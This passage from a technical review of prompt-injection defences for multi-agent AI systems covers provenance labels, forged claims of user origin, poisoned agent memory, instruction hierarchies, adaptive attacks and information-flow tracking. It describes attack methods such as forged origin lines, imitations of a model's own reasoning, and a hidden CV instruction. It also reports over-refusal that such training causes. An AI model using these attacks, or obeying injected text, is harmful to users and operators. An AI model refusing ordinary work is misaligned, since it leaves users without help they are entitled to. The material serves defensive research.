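With the strong label, GLM-5.3 on OpenClaw refused all 20 attacks and registered all 20 calculators, so it was distinguishing between harmful and harmless requests. On Claude Code it refused all 20 of both, so its perfect defence score there may show only that it had stopped installing tools for other agents. The label's wording allows either behaviour. It warns against following embedded instructions but also asks the model to reply as it would to a colleague. Since every task sent over A2A is an instruction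 from outside, the model has to decide which instructions count as embedded. The placeholder may also have helped OpenClaw, because a request from a peer named "user" could look more legitimate, but Han did not test that.

### False claims of origin

In half of the main experiment's runs, the attacker added one line before the request that falsely presented the message as coming directly from the user. The attack was otherwise unchanged. The table gives the share of runs in which the model failed to refuse. Each single-scaffold figure is based on 100 runs.

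| Scaffold | Weak label, no false claim | Weak label, false claim | Strong label, no false claim | Strong label, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| Hermes | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |
| All three | 61% | 69% | 25% | 42% |

The false claim did the most damage on Claude Code, where it quadrupled the breach rate under the strong label and eliminated that label's advantage over the weak one. On OpenClaw, the strong label remained effective, and the drop from 28% to 23% is small enough to be chance. The effect on Hermes was between these two.

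In the combined figures, the false claim multiplied the odds of a breach (breaches divided by refusals) by about 1.4 under the weak label and 2.2 under the strong label, a ratio of about 1.6. Han reports this interaction as an odds ratio of 2.10, estimated with a statistical model that also allows for differences between scaffolds and language models. The 95% confidence interval is 1.11 to 3.98, so the forgery probably did weaken the strong label, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even with the false claim, the strong label's breach rate was 42%, below the weak label's 61% without the claim.

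Combined figures also hide some extreme cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the strong label failed to refuse in 10% of runs on both Claude Code and OpenClaw. When the attacker added the false claim, the rate rose to 85% on Claude Code and fell to 5% on OpenClaw. With 20 runs per group, only differences above about 43 points are reliable, but the 80-point gap is well above that. The model and the false claim were the same, so the gap must come from the surrounding context. The scaffolds differ in their prompts, where they place the system-prompt half of the label and how they store memory, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

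Han also tested a weak attacker, with a single family of attacks and one forged line that stayed the same after failures. The 23% on OpenClaw could rise if an attacker revised the line, as the success rate against marking rose when Lee and Tiwari reworked their attack. However, the test scaffolds let any authenticated agent request any kind of task, and a deployment that restricted what each peer could request might stop some of these attacks before the model read them.

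### Why a false claim of origin can work

The scaffold's label and the attacker's false claim reach the model in one sequence of text, so the model has to infer who wrote which words. Research on role confusion, in which a model attributes text to the wrong speaker, suggests that models often infer this from how the text sounds.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured the effect inside the models. Chat models receive text with markers that assign each part to a role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. The researchers wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for each of five roles, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

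They then applied the probe to real users' messages that they had marked as tool output. In all four models tested, the probe still gave a probability of between 76% and 88% that the text came from a user, which suggests that the markers did not govern how the models perceived it. Plain statements of origin within the text also affected the probe's score. When the researchers wrapped the same malicious request in 212 framings, those claiming to come from the user made up 24% of the framings but all of the top 5% on the probe's user score.

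This score also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the success rate was 2% in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. This correlation does not prove causation, but Ye and colleagues found stronger causal evidence in a separate experiment, where they attacked models with imitations of the models' own reasoning. Rewriting the imitations in a different style while keeping the same argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The probe measurements cover four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models might distinguish roles better.

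Tests on newer models give little reason to expect that. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when the user asked for it and when a tool result impersonated the user. Claude Opus 5 did so in 29% of cases when the user asked and 30% when the tool result impersonated the user, so the imitation had about as much authority as the user. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 50% and 48%. Claude Opus 4.8 was less likely to obey the imitation (22%) than the user (35%). The attacker in these tests could insert any characters into the tool result, whereas some real tools filter them.

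Edelman and colleagues find that models identify the speaker from both the content of a message and the formatting around it, in proportions that vary by model. They therefore disagree with the view that models rely on style alone. In principle, a model could identify the speaker reliably from the special symbols that mark the start of each message in chat formats, because outside text cannot contain them. During ordinary training, however, a message's style and apparent layout identify the speaker almost as well, so training puts little pressure on the model to rely on the symbols. Han's labels lack this safeguard because they are ordinary words that anyone can type.

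A model can obey the wrong text even when its internal state contains the information about who may give orders. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models the same command either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. A probe could tell the two cases apart from the model's internal state even when quotation marks and other formatting were misleading, with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

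The researchers then altered the component of Qwen-2.5-7B's internal state that tracked this distinction while the model chose between two tools. Altering it in the earlier layers, where the distinction was already readable, never changed the choice, but altering it in later layers changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. A model might therefore represent a label internally without acting on it. This result is compatible with the work on role confusion, because the user's own message in these prompts stated how to treat the command, and no attacker was impersonating anyone.

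The remedy is to base claims of origin on something outside the attacker's text. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an outsider who copied the name of a live agent's owner on the chat service Discord. In the original channel, the agent noticed the deception because it checked the account's permanent ID number as well as the display name. When the outsider tried again in a new private channel, the agent accepted the name and prepared privileged actions. Han likewise concludes that a label becomes evidence only when something such as a message signature binds it to the sender. Han's experiments included no such mechanism.

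### What the agent remembers

A message's label is only one influence on the receiving agent, which also responds to the rest of its context, including its own notes. In the memory experiment, Han gave the receiving agent a short record of an earlier request like the one in the attack. In one version the agent had refused, and in another it had complied and the tool had run without errors. Two other conditions included both records, in opposite orders. Han ran 320 attacks, all with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and took the rates without memory from the main experiment. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the model did not refuse.

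| Scaffold, label and attack | No memory | Remembers refusing | Remembers complying | Both, refusal last | Both, compliance last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, strong label | 10% | 0% | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| Claude Code, strong label, false claim | 85% | 5% | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| OpenClaw, weak label | 55% | 20% | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| OpenClaw, strong label | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| All four | 40% | 6% | 81% | 41% | 44% |

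Han concludes that memory affected behaviour more than any label did. This holds when the two memories are compared with each other, because this model's breach rate was 75 points higher when it remembered complying than when it remembered refusing, while replacing the weak label with the strong one changed the rate by 67 points. Compared with no memory, however, remembering compliance added 41 points and remembering a refusal removed 34, both less than the label's effect.

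The individual rows are stronger evidence. On Claude Code, remembering compliance raised the breach rate under the strong label from 10% to 80%. The published totals imply that the same model on the same scaffold failed to refuse in 75% or 80% of runs with the weak label and no memory. One remembered act of compliance therefore cancelled the strong label's advantage over the weak one. Remembering a refusal had a similarly large effect in the other direction, reducing the breach rate for the attack with the false claim from 85% to 5%.

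When the agent remembered both, the order of the records made little difference, and in three of the four rows the rate returned to roughly its level without memory. In the fourth, OpenClaw with the weak label, the mixed memories still left the agent easier to persuade.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Han chose the four combinations partly for their breach rates in the main experiment and did not rerun the no-memory condition, so some of the extreme starting values may be due to chance and would have moved towards the middle in a rerun anyway. Both records also describe the tool that the attack then asks for, so the agent may simply be repeating its last decision on a familiar request. In that case, a remembered refusal might not help against a new kind of attack.

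An agent's first-person notes may also carry more weight than a message from outside because the model treats them as its own conclusions. Models do not reliably distinguish their own output from other text. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on whether they or the user had produced an item. The models recognised their own output almost perfectly when the task demanded little memory, but lost this advantage after a delay in the conversation.

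Labels can cover memory too. In the earlier paper, Han copied the memory left by a successful attack into another Hermes agent that had refused every attack until then. The attack then succeeded in 7 of 20 runs. After Han added a warning label to the agent's memories, the agent again refused all 20 attacks. The later experiment used no such label and did not test whether an attacker could write the record directly. An attacker might not need to. An agent that saves a note after each task would record its own compliance the first time an attack succeeded, and that note would be in its context when the next message arrived.

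## Training and building models to respect provenance

Developers can also change the model itself so that it treats text according to its origin. They either train it on examples in which sources conflict, or alter the network so that every token carries a record of its source. Both methods use information the scaffold already has, but the protection depends on what the model has learned.

### Instruction hierarchies and structured queries

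In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool output when instructions conflict. Models trained on this hierarchy became safer and better at following instructions, according to *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026). OpenAI has since added a level for developers, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists the levels as system, developer, user and tool responses.

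The instruction hierarchy depends on the special symbols that mark each message's role in the chat format. Edelman and colleagues found that ordinary training gives a model little reason to rely on these symbols. Hierarchy training therefore adds examples in which the model has to choose between sources.

Structured queries apply the same idea to a single boundary. Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2024 with a system called StruQ. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), StruQ uses reserved tokens to separate the trusted request from the untrusted data within the input, and trains the model to follow only the request.

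Chen's later systems, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, train on pairs of responses. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the data contain the range of numbers and an injected demand for an anagram of the word "fire". The preferred response is the program, and the rejected one is the anagram. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the model more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the rejected one. The original model generates the preferred response from the request without the injection and the rejected response from the attacker's request alone, so nobody has to write them by hand.

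OpenAI has extended hierarchy training with reinforcement learning. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between levels of the hierarchy, generating new attacks throughout training. The model's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers warn that such training can teach a model to refuse too much, and that a model may seem to break the hierarchy when it cannot carry out the instruction.

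Many models still do not reliably follow the intended ranking of roles. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes tests of 14 open-weight models with conflicting instructions in different parts of the context. The models followed a policy less often when it was sent first in the system or developer message, which is meant to outrank user messages, than when the same text was sent first in a user message with a written label. The gap appeared in all 26 combinations of model and mode and ranged from 6% to 49%.

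### Where a message from another agent ranks

These hierarchies have no obvious place for a message from another agent. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the system prompt first, followed by the user, the conversation history and tool responses. *Position, Role or Label?* also covers configuration files and saved notes, but not other agents. A scaffold that passes messages between agents therefore has to give each message a role designed for something else.

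In the example company, the planner's message to the sender is a legitimate order. The reader's summary is a report, which the planner should use without obeying any instructions in it. If the scaffold delivers both as user messages, the outsider's paragraph gets the user's authority. If it delivers both as tool responses, a well-trained sender has reason to ignore the planner's orders. Adding a single level for all other agents would not help, because the right level depends on which agent is writing to which and what it may ask for.

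*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the problem to role labels that developers fix during training, although agents read text from many kinds of sources. It instead gives each instruction a level of authority based on how much the system's designer trusts its source, and one message can contain instructions at several levels. *Seeing Through Conflicts* mentions a benchmark with up to 12 levels. The company could use such a scheme to rank the planner's orders first, the reader's summary second, and any text from the email last. But the reader's model wrote the summary, so the scaffold cannot easily identify which words came from the email.

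Chen and colleagues distinguish three goals for a defence. A model could disregard injected content altogether, process it as data without obeying it, or follow an instruction in untrusted data only if it is consistent with the trusted request. Agents that work together often need the third, since a useful report may recommend an action. Chen and colleagues trained their model for the first goal and regard the third as an open problem. They warn that an instruction can look relevant to a task without being authorised by the trusted request.

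Text can also continue to affect a model outside the role it arrived in. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports 2,002 paired test episodes with a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, whose training reduced the success of ordinary injections from 18.7% to zero. Injections written to wait for a later user message still succeeded in 11.8% of episodes, always at the later step. By then, the planted instruction was in the conversation history, and the message that triggered it came from the user. A summary sent from one agent to another similarly moves text out of its original role.

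### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The best-known test of defences like these is *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the others target prompt injection.

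In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes several attack texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the responses and uses the best texts to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop with gradient calculations, reinforcement learning and a genetic search, choosing for each defence the method they thought most likely to work. They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

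| Defence | What it does | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark parts of the context or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on structured queries | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on pairs of responses | 96% |
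| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data make a model forget a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The researchers tested each defence on the benchmarks its developers had used or on similar ones, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. Comparing each defence with its own earlier results is more informative. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for tasks such as handling email and travel bookings, 2% of fixed attacks had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, but the search attack raised the success rate to 96%. Most successful attacks on the training-based defences imitated system messages, which suggests that the models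 had learned to ignore familiar attack wording more than to check the role of each message.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Many attacks of both kinds presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

### Training on stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues argued that training works only if developers search for strong attacks during training, as researchers had already found with image classifiers. *SecPO*, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, did this for prompt injection and also changed the DPO loss that Meta-SecAlign uses.

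DPO holds the trained model close to the original model, so that it does not lose its general abilities. The original model, however, obeys injections, so DPO also preserves some of the behaviour that the training is meant to remove. Chen and colleagues therefore define an ideal model, which responds to an injected input as the original model would respond to the same input without the injection:

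π_ideal(y | x_inj) = π₀(y | x_clean).

Here π₀ is the original model, and the notation gives the probability of a response *y* to an input *x*. No ideal model exists, but the right-hand side is easy to calculate during training, because the developers made each injected input by adding an attack to a clean one. The new loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x_inj) / π₀(y_w | x_clean)] − β log [π(y_l | x_inj) / π₀(y_l | x_clean)] ),

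where π is the model in training, y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The only change from DPO is that π₀ receives the clean input. This gives more weight to the examples in which the injection did most to sway the original model.

Chen and colleagues also strengthened the attacks used in training. For each example, one language model wrote eight variants of the injection in each of 30 rounds. The model in training responded, and a third model scored the results. The best of the 240 attempts went into the training data. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers then reused the attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model from Alibaba.

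| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks on AgentDojo that succeed | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo that succeed within 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Strong fixed attacks on DTaP, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

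The adaptive test had only 80 combinations of task and attack, so 8.8% means seven successful attacks, and the true rate could plausibly be twice as high. Meta-SecAlign allowed 63, so the improvement is still far too large to be chance. Both changes contributed. On a separate instruction-following benchmark, training on the stronger attacks alone reduced adaptive attack success against Qwen from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 13.3%.

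Commercial models vary greatly in how many attacks they allow. Chen and colleagues ran the same 80 adaptive tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which allowed 11.3% of the attacks, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which allowed 90%. The published rate for the older GPT-5.2 on these tests was 86%. GPT-5.5's lower rate may reflect the attack models that OpenAI has used in training each of its production models since GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.5 also had reasoning switched on and, according to Chen and colleagues, other proprietary defences. They also collected results from a different set of AgentDojo tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 allowed 14.3% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed 97.6%.

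GPT-Red is OpenAI's strongest attack model. During training, it edits a tool response or file that a defending model is about to read, sees the result and revises the attack. GPT-Red is rewarded when the attack works, and the defender is rewarded for resisting it and finishing its original task, so as each model improves, the other trains against a harder opponent. In one successful attack, GPT-Red wrote a search result that imitated the defender's reasoning, and the defender then treated the text as its own. Ye and colleagues also succeeded with this kind of imitation.

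Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red reliably breaks OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, which allowed 11.3% of attacks in the academic test. The 11.3% figure therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train the next model, GPT-5.6, and considers it the company's most robust model to prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues still write that robustness is "far from solved".

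Greater resistance can also reduce usefulness. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of ordinary tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which an agent must use what it reads to decide what to do next. Chen and colleagues inspected the results and attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to excessive refusals.

### Provenance inside the network

The training methods above leave the network's design unchanged and rely on the model to learn what the role symbols mean. Another approach gives the network a separate signal for each token's origin. A model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, before processing it, and normally adds information about the token's position. In 2024, Tong Wu and colleagues also added a vector for the token's level in the hierarchy, which *Seeing Through Conflicts* calls an instruction embedding. Sanjay Kariyappa and Edward Suh later added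 such a signal to the network's intermediate layers as well.

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) takes this further by letting origin control how much one token attends to another. The scaffold uses each token's source to assign it to one of four rings, a term borrowed from operating systems, and does not examine the text for signs of an attack. Ring 0 is the system prompt, Ring 1 is the model's own output, Ring 2 is the user's input and other trusted content, and Ring 3 is untrusted outside content.

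The ring enters the network in two places. The input vector for token *i* becomes

xᵢ = token vector + α × ring vector,

where the training sets both the ring vector and α, a number that controls the strength of the signal. Without α, the network's later steps could drown out the ring vector as the token vectors grow. The ring also affects the attention score, which determines how much token *i* draws on token *j*:

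aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ).

The first term is the ordinary score, calculated from the content of the two tokens. The second depends only on their rings, *r*. Training starts with B at zero for most pairs and at a large negative number, −δ, when a token in Ring 1 or 2 attends to a token in Ring 3. The model turns scores into weights with an exponential function, so subtracting δ multiplies the weight by e^(−δ) before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. With a δ of 10, for example, the untrusted token's weight would shrink by a factor of about 22,000 before rescaling, regardless of its content.

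Zhang, Huang and Gu added these parts to existing models and trained them in two stages. The first stage used 105,000 ordinary examples, mostly conversations with some mathematics, code and exam questions, to restore the abilities that the new parts had disrupted. It also pushed apart the vectors for the system prompt and the user. The second stage used 60,200 examples, about 40% of them containing an injected instruction, and taught the model to answer as if the injection were absent.

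The table compares four versions of Llama-3-8B: the original model, one with similar fine-tuning but without the new parts, one with the full design, and the full design after the researchers set B to zero. The first four rows use fixed attacks, and only SEP resembles the training data. The two white-box attacks had full access to the model's parameters.

| Attacks that succeed | Original | Fine-tuning only | Full design | B set to zero |
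|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 72.0% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% | 77.8% |
| DataSentinel test set | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 67.6% |
| GCG, white-box | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% | Not tested |
| NeuExe, white-box | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% | Not tested |

Fine-tuning alone handled attacks like those in the training data, and the new design helped most with unfamiliar ones. The difference was larger for Mistral-7B, where PI-Attack succeeded 17.8% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 0.03% of the time with the full design. The last column suggests that nearly all of the protection came from B. However, the model trained with B present and had little need to learn from the ring vectors, so they might still work alone.

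The training did only modest harm to general ability in the tests. A language model compared the trained model's answers to 805 ordinary requests with the original model's, with 50% meaning equal quality. The full design scored 48.8% for Llama, 60.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 42.7% for Mistral. Fine-tuning alone scored 58.1% for Llama. That nine-point gap is more than chance would usually produce with 805 requests, although Zhang, Huang and Gu describe the two versions as statistically indistinguishable. Without the first training stage, scores fell to between 18% and 29% across the four models they tested.

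These requests contained no untrusted documents, and the design is likely to reduce performance most when such documents are present, because the network suppresses everything in Ring 3, including harmless information. In the second training stage, the researchers put only the injected instruction in Ring 3 and left the surrounding document in Ring 2. A real scaffold could do this only if it had already identified the attack text, in which case it could delete that text. If it put the whole email in Ring 3, the reader would have trouble summarising the invoice question, but if it put the email in Ring 2, the attack would not be suppressed.

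Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate content in Ring 3 and suggest using more rings or weaker suppression for sources with mixed trust. Weaker suppression would bring back some of the risk. They did not test the kinds of search or reinforcement-learning attacks that had defeated most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### Lower rates without a limit

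Training changes how often, on average, a model obeys injections like those in its training data, but an attacker needs only one injection that works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, an attacker who makes 800 attempts has a 55% chance of at least one success. Real attackers usually do better than this because they learn from each failure.

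The probabilities a model assigns to responses don't put an upper limit on how often attacks can succeed. Chen and colleagues showed that their loss made the rejected responses far less probable than DPO did, but they measured this on the training inputs. Attackers can write inputs that the developers never tried, and no calculation shows how the model will respond to all of them. By contrast, a scaffold rule that blocks secret data at the mail tool works the same way on every attempt.

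Developers can reasonably reply that few attackers make 800 attempts. Someone who plants a paragraph in an email often gets one try and may never see the agent's response, and training works best against fixed attacks of this kind. It also makes other attacks more expensive. The average cost of a successful adaptive attack on Chen's Qwen model rose from $5.92 without the new training to $34.90 with it. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model alone can be very robust, but they recommend several layers of defence because sandboxes have failed as well.

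This case is weaker when an attacker can test attacks in advance. Anyone can do so privately on an open model, or on a commercial one through its public interface, and then send only the text that worked. If a company's agents all run on one model, that text may work at every hop. A success rate of 8.8% across many tasks therefore doesn't mean that a particular infection has an 8.8% chance of passing from one agent to the next.

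The attacks that still worked against Chen's model were also hard to recognise. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task. In one, a project's documentation claimed that the tests would pass only if the agent wrote and ran an extra program that hashed data with MD5, a weak hash function. The agent did so and then finished the repair the user had asked for. Chen and colleagues expect future attacks to be even harder to recognise, such as a false bug report that contains no instruction but leads the agent to install the attacker's software.

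## How a label spreads through a language model

An attack can work without containing anything that looks like an instruction, so a scaffold can't rely on detecting attacks in the text. The scaffold can instead record where each text came from and track which outputs that text may have influenced. This tracking is difficult because the model reads labelled text and writes new text that has no label yet.

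### The join rule

The standard solution applies Denning's combining rule to the whole context, so that the output gets the join of the labels of everything in it:

label(y) = ℓ(c₁) ⊔ ℓ(c₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(cₙ).

Here *y* is the model's output, c₁ to cₙ are the texts in its context, ℓ(c) is the label of text c, and ⊔ is the join, which Denning wrote as ⊕. The output is untrusted if any text in the context is untrusted, and secret if any is secret.

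In the three-agent company, suppose that the developer's instructions and the employee's requests count as trusted and public. Starting from the outsider's email, the rule gives these labels:

| Step | What the context adds to the instructions and request | Label of the output |
|---|---|---|
| The reader summarises the email | The email (untrusted, public) | Untrusted, public |
| The planner writes a plan | The summary (untrusted, public) and the customer list (trusted, secret) | Untrusted, secret |
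| The sender drafts a message | The plan (untrusted, secret) | Untrusted, secret |
| The planner later answers a question about prices | The published price list (trusted, public), with the summary and customer list still in its history | Untrusted, secret |

The last row shows label creep, because the mail tool would have to refuse an answer that comes from a list the company has already published. Everything the planner writes stays untrusted and secret until the scaffold clears its context, and so does everything that other agents write after reading its messages. If the planner has saved a note to memory, the label returns when the agent next loads the note, even after the context has been cleared.

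The scaffold has no simple way to tell which inputs mattered, so it applies the rule even to a sentence about prices, where it seems excessive. Attention weights come from an exponential function, so no earlier token gets a weight of exactly zero. The model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so a slight early shift can change the rest of the answer.

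Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* that taint tracking in ordinary programs can follow a fixed rule for each operation, whereas a language model's behaviour results from minimising its errors in training. For now, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts giving a model's output the union of its input labels, and it lists a more precise rule among the open problems.

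The advantage of this strictness is that no wording in the email can produce an output with a trusted label, as long as every text in the context has a correct label.

Scaffolds can also limit label creep by controlling what enters each context. If an output must be trusted and public, the scaffold can give the model only trusted, public documents. The planner could answer the price question in a fresh context without the email. This doesn't work when nobody knows beforehand how the output will be used, for example when one agent's summary might later go to several others.

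### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Siddiqui and colleagues developed permissive propagation for such cases. In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A reliable search result gives approximately 8.4 million and an unreliable one gives around 8 million. The model answers "approximately 8.4 million". The join rule labels this answer untrusted, although the reliable result alone would have been enough to produce it.

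Their test of influence asks how probable the same answer *y* would have been without the less trusted documents. For a prompt *x* and a full set of documents *C*, the scaffold may drop to a smaller set *C′* if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ, with U = −(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gives to the successive tokens of the answer. The quantity after the minus sign in U is the perplexity, which is 1 when every token has probability 1 and rises as the probabilities fall. The constant λ sets how much extra perplexity the developer will accept.

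Suppose the tokens of an answer have a geometric mean probability of 0.8 when the model sees all the documents, which gives a perplexity of 1.25. If the mean falls to 0.7 without the unreliable result, the perplexity rises to 1.43. This increase of 0.18 is within the limit of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used for agents, so the scaffold can drop the unreliable result. If the mean fell to 0.5, the perplexity would rise to 2, which exceeds the limit, and the answer would remain untrusted.

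The full procedure has four steps.

1. The model answers from the full context.
2. The scaffold removes all documents with labels stricter than a candidate label and tests how probable the answer still is.
3. If the answer passes, the model runs again on the reduced context and writes a new answer.
4. The scaffold discards the first answer and returns the new one with the better label.

With only two labels, such as trusted and untrusted, step 2 needs only one test. If every document has its own label, the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

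Siddiqui and colleagues built two versions. The prompt-based version puts the documents in the context, as most scaffolds do. The other uses a *k*-nearest-neighbour language model, which calculates one set of next-token probabilities without the documents and a second set from the retrieved passages most similar to the current text, then blends the two. Testing a smaller set of documents changes only the second set of probabilities, so this version needs only one extra model run per question. They compared both versions with introspection, in which the model names the documents it used. They ran all the tests on Llama 2, a model family from 2023.

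| Test | Llama 2 size | Prompt-based | Nearest-neighbour | Introspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds exactly the right labels for questions about personal records | 7 billion parameters | 86% | 53% | 2% |
| Finds exactly the right labels for questions about personal records | 70 billion | 86% | 58% | 13% |
| Improves the label in agent conversations where this is possible | 7 billion | 17 of 20 | Not reported | 9 of 20 |
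| Improves the label in agent conversations where this is possible | 70 billion | 19 of 20 | Not reported | 16 of 20 |

The records test was hard because each question came with 14 separately labeled documents, which gives more than 16,000 possible combinations of labels. On a third set of questions, about pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, the join rule was needlessly strict for 647 of 3,465 questions, or 19%. The prompt-based version corrected 57% of these with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one.

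The 85% improvement the paper highlights for agents is based on 20 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 60%. With the larger model, the difference between 19 and 16 out of 20 could also be due to chance. The best value of λ differed between the datasets, so a developer would have to tune it for each new use.

An attacker gains little if the test underestimates a document's influence. Suppose the outsider's email shaped the planner's answer, but the test classifies the email as unimportant. The scaffold still discards that answer and gives the trusted label to a second one, generated without the email in context. The mistake makes the answer worse. When the model needed the untrusted document, the second answer's similarity to the correct one fell by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

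The safety therefore comes from running the model again, not from the accuracy of the test. If a developer skipped step 3 and put the better label on the original answer, any attack that fooled the test would get its text labelled as trusted.

Attackers keep some influence even with step 3 in place. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider can add distracting material that stops the label from improving. The email still affects whether the scaffold finds a trusted answer, though not the wording of that answer. A trusted source can also make a claim trusted by repeating it. Siddiqui and colleagues regard this as a useful form of endorsement, as when a university's IT department confirms advice from an unknown website. But if the scaffold trusts all internal mail, an employee could accidentally endorse the outsider's paragraph by forwarding it to a colleague.

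Permissive propagation would improve the label on the planner's answer about prices, because that answer doesn't depend on the email. It can't improve the labels on the reader's summary or a reply to the invoice question, since both depend on what the outsider wrote.

### Measuring influence in bits

Permissive propagation makes decisions about whole documents. Geometric Information Flow (GIF), a method from Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), instead assigns a number to any stretch of tokens, called a span, to estimate how much it affects the output. Classical information-flow control requires that untrusted input have no effect on trusted output. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues argue that this requirement is too strong for language models because any token may weakly affect any later one.

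GIF considers what would happen if small random noise *U* changed the vectors that represent one span's tokens while the rest of the prompt stayed fixed. The quantity of interest is the mutual information I(U; Y), the number of bits that the next token *Y* reveals about the noise. It is zero if the noise doesn't affect the output.

Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, because it means averaging over every possible value of the noise. Štorek and colleagues therefore approximate the model near the prompt with a simple linear channel, for which the answer has a formula:

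GIF = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + τλᵢ).

Here τ is the variance of the noise, and the λᵢ (unrelated to the λ of permissive propagation) are the eigenvalues of the matrix M = JᵀWᵀFWJ. The matrix J describes how the model's internal state responds to small changes in the span, and W turns that state into a score for each possible next token. The matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ describes how changes in the scores shift the next-token probabilities *p*. A large eigenvalue means a small change to the span in some direction changes the output a lot.

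In one example, a hiring agent should recommend only candidates with at least five years' experience in Python and machine learning. A candidate without that experience hides an instruction in their CV to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text. A scaffold could treat this as a violation, because the untrusted text influenced the decision more than the criteria did.

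Štorek and colleagues report that GIF caught almost all the violations in three benchmarks of prompt injection and privacy leaks. This measure, called recall, doesn't count false alarms. In the full system, a second language model reviews the evidence before any decision. With GIF's help, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 did this review as well as GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, at less than one eightieth of the cost. But hostile text can also influence the reviewing model. Scores from a small model also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, which could make GIF usable with commercial models whose internals are hidden.

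The method comes with a proof that it is "locally sound":

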